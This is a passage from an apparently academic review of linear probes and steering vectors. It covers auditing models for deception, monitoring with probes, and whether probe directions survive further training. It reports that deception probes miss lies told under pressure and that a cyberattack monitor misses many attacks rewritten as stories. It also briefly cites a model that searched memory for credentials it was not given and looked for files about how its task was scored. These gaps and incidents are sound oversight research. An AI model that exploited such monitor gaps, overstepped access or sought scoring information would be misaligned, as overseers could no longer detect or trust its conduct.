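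It is unclear how far this contradicts the other studies, because Bas and Novak describe their measure of separation both as a difference between activations and as a difference between judged trait scores. Neither accounts for variation within the classes. They also measured success by how strongly the steered text showed the trait, not by how much steering had changed it, so a trait the model already showed would count as a success. The result is a good reason not to rely on the raw distance between classes, but it does not test whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts steering success.

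In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this disagreement as a reason to doubt that separation can predict steering. They argue that the best steering direction differs between prompts because the change needed on each prompt combines several overlapping concepts. Two steering vectors can make the same angle with that direction but have different perpendicular components, and this component may strengthen the target concept or a competing one. Their theory implies that we can estimate the component's size but not whether it will help. This would explain why a vector that works on average still fails on many prompts. Separation could still correlate with steering success across datasets.

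In free text, how consistently difference vectors point in the same direction may predict steering success better than the raw distance between classes. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measured how closely 500 difference vectors aligned for each concept just before the model began its answer. Layers with close alignment were more likely to allow strong steering. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) instead predicts success from the activations in the first few steps after steering begins, using 1.4 million steered texts on 150 concepts. On new concepts, its macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the outcome classes, was about 0.7. This method can avoid the need to generate a full answer, but it requires steering the model first.

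*Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that individual sparse autoencoder features in crowded regions need a smaller push to cause refusal than isolated ones. A push along a crowded feature also moves the activation along its neighbours, which may contribute to the same behaviour.

### Correlation and cause

The signal-to-noise ratio cannot itself make steering work. If we multiply the second coordinate in the two-dimensional example by 10 and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, the ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.005. But the model's outputs, the best linear separation and the effect of adding the mean difference all stay the same. If the ratio predicts steering in real models, it must be because of the coordinates that training tends to produce, or because some other property affects both the ratio and steering.

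Braun suggests that consistent differences, good separation and reliable steering may all result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. The measured separation could also depend on the choice of examples. Adding questions on more varied topics without changing the mean difference raises the variance within the classes and lowers the separation ratio, but the steering vector stays the same and so has the same effect on the same test prompts.

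To find out whether class separation affects how well steering works, researchers would have to change the separation. They could fine-tune copies of a model so that the activations of each class at one layer lie closer together in some copies and further apart in others, while keeping the mean difference fixed. They would then steer every copy at the same level of side effects. Braun considers such experiments infeasible because we cannot identify a behaviour's true representation, but changing the measured separation does not require knowing it.

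The later layers should stay frozen at first. If they are nearly linear, adding the same mean difference should have about the same average effect in every copy, however tight the classes are. Tighter classes might still reduce the number of examples that move the wrong way, because the later layers would receive more similar activations. Repeating the experiment with trainable later layers would test whether a model learns to rely more on a direction that separates the classes more cleanly.

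## What goes wrong in steering and auditing when the claims are confused?

When researchers confuse the three claims, they use directions for untested purposes. They may try to control a model with a vector that only detects a concept, or treat a probe's failure to detect deception as proof that a model is honest. Both mistakes matter most in audits, where someone has to decide whether a model is safe to use.

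### A chain of inference with missing premises

The confusions form a chain of inferences, each missing a premise it needs: gradient descent favours large margins, so models represent concepts linearly, so a probe finds the concept, so the probe's direction controls behaviour, so an audit can trust that direction.

1. From large margins to linear concepts: the margin theorems assume separable classes, and in a network's own training those classes are the training labels. The missing premise is that training also makes other concepts separable, such as truth or deception, which nobody labelled.
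2. From linear concepts to a probe that finds the concept: the missing premise is that the probe's training data distinguish the concept from everything that correlates with it.
3. From an accurate probe to control: the missing premise is that later layers respond to a push along the probe's direction, and respond in the intended way.
4. From control to a trustworthy audit: the missing premise is that the direction remains accurate and effective in the conditions that the audit is about, such as new kinds of deception, longer texts or a later version of the model.

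Any of these premises can be true in a particular case. For example, pushing along the difference between two unembedding vectors always changes the odds of those two tokens as intended. But evidence for one premise does not support the next, so an audit that relies on the whole chain needs evidence for each.

### Linear separability inferred from a nonlinear probe

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the last-layer activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B. They conclude that safety information in the model is "organized in linearly separable form" and that simple classifiers can use it. However, their probe is a nonlinear neural network with six layers. They report 12.6 million parameters, although the layer sizes they list add up to about 13.9 million. A linear probe on the same activations would have 4,097 parameters.

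The probe's F1 scores were 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0, three datasets of harmful and harmless examples. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful examples that the probe flags). These scores do not establish linear separability, because a network of this kind can score well even when no hyperplane separates the classes. On BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0, even the nonlinear boundary misclassified many new examples.

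Fitting a linear classifier to the same activations would have tested the claim directly. The WildJailbreak experiment used roughly 80,000 training prompts, nearly ten times Cover's capacity of 8,192 for 4,096 dimensions. Random labels on that many points would almost never be linearly separable, so a hyperplane that separated the classes without errors would have been real evidence for the claim.

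The results do support the more modest claim that a nonlinear probe can decode harmfulness from new examples of the same kinds. The probe ran in under a millisecond, and its F1 on AEGIS 2.0 was 83.5%, slightly above the 81.9% of WildGuard, a separate safety model with 7 billion parameters. Without a classifier that receives only the text, we cannot tell how much of the probe's performance comes from the wording. The WildJailbreak score covers only plainly worded requests, because Khatri and colleagues left out the disguised ones. None of the detector's practical advantages depends on linear separability, so the paper would lose little by dropping that claim.

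### An audit with a deception probe

Suppose an auditor trains a linear probe to distinguish a model's honest answers from its deceptive ones, and the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.97 on new answers. The auditor concludes that the model represents deception, that subtracting the probe's direction will make the model honest, and that the model is not deceiving anyone when the probe does not flag its answers.

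Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) describe a real example in *The Geometry of Lies*. They trained a linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on statements paired with honest and deceptive instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.971 on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers from other situations. Their experiments are relevant to all three conclusions.

#### Does the model represent deception?

The AUROC shows that some difference between these honest and deceptive answers is linearly decodable, but that difference may not be deception. In one dataset that Al Zami and colleagues used, the model sometimes denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it knows. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

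To remove this shortcut, the researchers compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer." They tested three directions derived from activations while the model played deceptive and honest characters. These directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, below the 97.5th percentile for random directions (0.733). A direction based on whether the model knows the answer scored 0.793, and the ordinary probe scored 0.779. The probe therefore seems to have used something beyond the wording, although the lies and the honest answers were responses to different questions.

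*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can learn the wrong label even with perfect test results. In a simple game, a model receives a secret bit (0 or 1) and should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on conversations with allies could have learned either one.

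For a Gemma-2-9B model trained to play the game, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. The required answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. A new probe, fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals, decoded the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. An auditor who used only the first probe might have wrongly concluded that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

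More testing on allies would not have revealed the problem. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified new conversations with allies perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. The game is artificial, and the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probes may only be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu also gave the probe fitted on both kinds of conversation about twice as many examples. Even so, the game shows that the auditor's data need to include cases in which deception and its usual correlates do not occur together, such as honest denials, false statements made in good faith, and fiction.

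#### Does subtracting the direction make the model honest?

This is a claim about steerability, so the AUROC does not support it. Al Zami and colleagues steered the model in 27 role-play scenarios that gave it an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding their main role-play direction reduced the model's disclosure rate from 0.48 to 0.20. The accurate probe's direction changed the rate by only −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.04). Two random directions did not reproduce the role-play direction's effect.

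The evidence is limited because the model gave only one answer per direction in each scenario, and a single AI model judged all the answers. The researchers also suspect that the role-play direction works by making the model talk like its deceptive characters. These results also come from pushing the model towards concealment, whereas an auditor wants to push it away from it.

Reversing a steering vector may not reverse its effect. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version of the model that searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not received. Researchers steered it along a sparse autoencoder feature they had labelled "unsafe and risky code". Weakening the feature reduced the searching because the model pursued the task by ordinary means, but strengthening it did too, because the model more often refused to continue.

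In some other settings, moderate steering along such features made misconduct more common, and strong steering made it rarer. Anthropic attributes this to the features representing both the forbidden action and its wrongness. If a deception direction is similar, subtracting it could also remove some of the model's caution. The auditor needs to test both adding and subtracting the direction at several strengths, and to judge the results by the model's answers. The probe's score can't be used for this, because subtracting the probe's direction lowers the score whether or not the model's behavior changes.

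#### Does silence mean that there is no deception?

A probe that flags nothing is reassuring only if it usually detects the kind of deception that might be occurring. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard deception probe for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.984 when the model had explicit instructions to lie, but 0.374 when the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. Even the best probe found afterwards for lies under pressure reached only 0.697.

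They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers explained only 3%. An average AUROC for "deception" can therefore hide a type of lie that the probe misses or ranks as less deceptive than honest examples.

A probe with a high AUROC can also fail to flag any lies. In the dataset of false denials, Al Zami and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. AUROC depends only on how lies rank relative to honest answers in the same dataset, so it can be high even when every score is below the threshold. When the researchers reset the threshold to allow 1% false alarms in each dataset, the probe caught 32% of the lies.

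### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive answers, flags 5% of honest ones, and 1% of all answers are deceptive. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and 9,900 are honest:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 95 | 5 |
| Honest answers | 495 | 9,405 |

The probability that an alarm is correct is therefore

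(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

The same probe would have a precision of 95% on a test set split equally between honest and deceptive answers. When only 1% of answers are deceptive, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%, with no loss of detection, for precision to reach even 50%.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 may detect fewer than 95% of deceptive answers at a 5% false-alarm rate. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the probe catches about 84% of deceptive answers at a 5% false-alarm rate and 63% at 1%. If 1% of answers are deceptive, its precision is about 15% at the first threshold and 39% at the second. An audit should therefore report both error rates at the threshold it will use.

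At the assumed rates, only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged answers are deceptive, so the absence of a flag lowers the probability that an answer is deceptive from 1% to about 0.05%. But if the model deceives in a way that the probe flags only 5% of the time, the same rate as for honest answers, the absence of a flag leaves the probability at 1%. Seeing no flags over thousands of answers would not help, because the probe would keep missing the same kind of deception.

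A precision of 16% can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a closer look. In the example, someone who reviewed 590 answers would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. Anthropic used features this way to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It flagged transcripts where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. An automated process removed uninteresting cases, such as transcripts where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and researchers reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. In one case, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored.

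### Monitoring and steering without the stronger claims

A probe used as a monitor needs to detect its target reliably under the conditions in which it will run. It doesn't need a direction that controls the model, or even a linear boundary. The probes that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models are a good example.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them under several changed conditions. The table shows the share of attacks that each method missed and includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, for comparison.

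| Type of attack | Linear probe on averaged activations | Selected attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations with several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories by an AI model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe looks reasonable on short prompts but misses nearly every attack in very long ones. Much of this failure comes from averaging over tokens. A harmful request that takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens contributes only about 0.01% of the average. The selected probe instead computes an attention-weighted score for each ten-token window and uses the highest. Training a standard attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

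The selected probe also raised false alarms, flagging 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct, even at its detection rate for short attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a combination in which a language model checks the cases where the probe's result is uncertain. When the language model checked 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. The results informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed. The selected probe still missed over 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories, so the system is not secure against determined attackers.

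The robot study described earlier also produced a useful monitor, even though its steering attempt failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe's estimate of how much of the task remained with the amount expected at that time, and the detector raised an alarm if the robot fell too far behind. For disturbances such as blurred or partly covered camera images, it distinguished failing from normal runs with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.894 for the best detector trained on examples of other disturbances. On new tasks, that kind of trained detector did better, scoring 0.917 against 0.851 for the probe-based one.

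This monitor can miss a robot doing the wrong task, because its probe hardly responds to the instruction. When the researchers asked for a different fruit in a separate test, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten attempts. The probe would probably have registered normal progress towards the wrong fruit.

Steering can likewise be useful when the developer doesn't know what the vector represents. A developer who wants a model to write more cheerfully can judge a vector by its effect on the text and its side effects. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts. This does not prove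 that the vectors represent something else, because the autoencoder may not have had an accurate feature for every concept. But it is a good reason not to treat successful steering as proof of what a vector represents.

### Tests for each claim

Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish between weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability, which gives an auditor a sensible order of tests. Their results also show how demanding the tests are.

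Weak decodability requires accurate predictions on new data of the same kind. The auditor should compare the probe with a classifier that receives only the text, and with probes fitted on shuffled labels. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that even large nonlinear probes predicted real progress much better than shuffled values. For a direction not fitted to labels, such as a role-play direction, random directions are a better baseline than an AUROC of 0.5. On the full dataset of false denials, Al Zami and colleagues found that the 97.5th percentile of AUROCs for random directions was 0.926. Even random directions could rank the answers well because so many answers differed systematically in wording.

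Strong decodability requires the probe to respond correctly when a change to the input changes the label. For a deception probe, this could mean keeping the reply the same but changing whether the model knows the answer. The robot probe from the first layer failed such a test when the instruction changed. A second probe, trained at layer 10 on examples with altered instructions, responded to the change, but its R² on ordinary data was 0.33, compared with 0.95 for the first probe.

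This is weaker evidence for strong decodability than the paper suggests. Strong decodability requires the same probe to work without retraining, but the new probe was trained on altered instructions. The paper also labels every altered instruction "no progress", because the robot had not carried out those tasks, so the probe may have learned to recognise a mismatch between the instruction and the scene. A better test would use new kinds of alteration and recordings in which the robot performs the task in the altered instruction.

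To count as steerability, Bhardwaj and colleagues require the steered model to act as it would if the input had really changed, not just to change in the right direction. The attempt described earlier failed this test because the robot's actions stayed far from those at the corresponding later point in a demonstration. But it used the first-layer probe, which was insensitive to instructions, rather than the more responsive probe from layer 10. Their statement that task progress "is not steerable" is therefore too broad, as they partly acknowledge in their discussion of limitations.

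Steering tests also need random baselines, because any large enough push can change behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed a model's representations of being tested, it compared the results with those of control vectors made from pairs of similar sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the representations moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse, while the control vectors had smaller or no significant effects.

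The same test should include a limit on side effects. Anthropic used a steering strength of about a tenth of the typical activation length, roughly the most it could use before noticeably unusual outputs appeared. Al Zami and colleagues used the largest strength at which none of their directions broke the model. Neither limit guarantees that every direction has equal side effects, so it is still worth measuring changes on unrelated prompts.

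Successful steering shows that pushing activations along a direction is enough to change behaviour. To find out whether the model relies on the direction, the auditor can remove each activation's component along it, replacing h by h − (h·v)v for a unit vector v in that direction. If the behaviour changes much more than after removing random directions of comparable importance, the model probably relies on something in that component. Fujisawa and Kondo made a similar comparison in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, for features specific to a version of Qwen3-4B trained further on mathematics. The features reappeared across training runs of the method that found them, but in 100 paired tests, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random control of equal size.

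As with concept erasure, a null result does not rule out that the model uses the concept, because later layers may recover what the auditor removed.

### Reusing a direction after further training

Developers often continue to train a model after an audit, so they need to know whether its directions will still work. Anthropic tried to explain how Claude Mythos Preview's misconduct had changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during this training, so it could not attribute changes in behaviour simply to features becoming more or less active. A steering result from one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, though the system card gives no figures for how many effects changed or by how much.

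A direction can lose its steering effect without losing accuracy as a probe. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a push along the discriminant direction makes the answer "TRUE" more likely if later layers use h₁ and less likely if they use ½h₁ + h₂. Further training could switch the later layers from h₁ to ½h₁ + h₂ without changing the activations, so the probe's AUROC would stay the same.

Detection can also deteriorate, though the evidence is mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. Probes from the base models had similar AUROCs on two kinds of successor model, although the safety direction had rotated by up to 35°. Similar AUROCs would be expected if activations vary equally in all directions, because a 35° rotation would then lower an AUROC of 0.97 only to about 0.94.

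*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a larger loss from another kind of update. Training Qwen2.5-3B on refusals lowered the AUROC of standard probes by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, while storing the model's weights at lower precision did not cause a similar loss. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), new probes fitted after the update recovered most of the lost accuracy, so most of the information was still there, but the old direction no longer matched it.

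The alarm threshold needs a separate check. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of honest answers, and an update raises every score by one standard deviation. The AUROC stays the same, but the false alarm rate rises to 26%. Changes in the prompts can have a similar effect. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that thresholds did not carry over from one dataset to another, and that in an independent set, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

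After an update, an auditor should test the old probe with its old threshold before fitting a new one, because fitting a new probe each time can itself create differences. When Jayabahu varied only the system prompt and fitted a new probe for each version, AUROCs in conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With one fixed probe, they ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The auditor also has to repeat the steering tests, because a new probe restores only detection.

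### The evidence that each conclusion requires

| Audit conclusion | Evidence required | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A hyperplane separates honest from deceptive answers | A linear classifier that separates far more examples than twice the number of dimensions, or does so with a large margin; comparison with shuffled labels | High accuracy from a nonlinear probe |
| A linear probe can recognise deceptive answers of a known kind | AUROC on new answers, compared with text-only classifiers and shuffled labels | Perfect separation of the training data |
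| The probe responds to deception and not to a correlated feature | Correct responses when deception changes but the wording and instructions do not, and the reverse | A high AUROC on data in which they always occur together |
| An alarm probably means deception | Both error rates at the threshold in use, and an estimate of how common deception is | AUROC, or precision on a balanced test set |
| Silence makes deception unlikely | A high detection rate for each relevant kind of deception, under realistic conditions and attempts at evasion | A high average detection rate |
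| Subtracting the direction makes the model more honest | More honest answers at several strengths, compared with random directions and with limited side effects | A lower probe score, or an effect from adding the direction |
| The model relies on the direction | A larger change in behaviour after removing it than after removing comparable random directions | Successful detection and steering |
| The direction still works after further training | New tests of detection at the old threshold, and of steering if anyone will use it for that | Results from the earlier version of the model |
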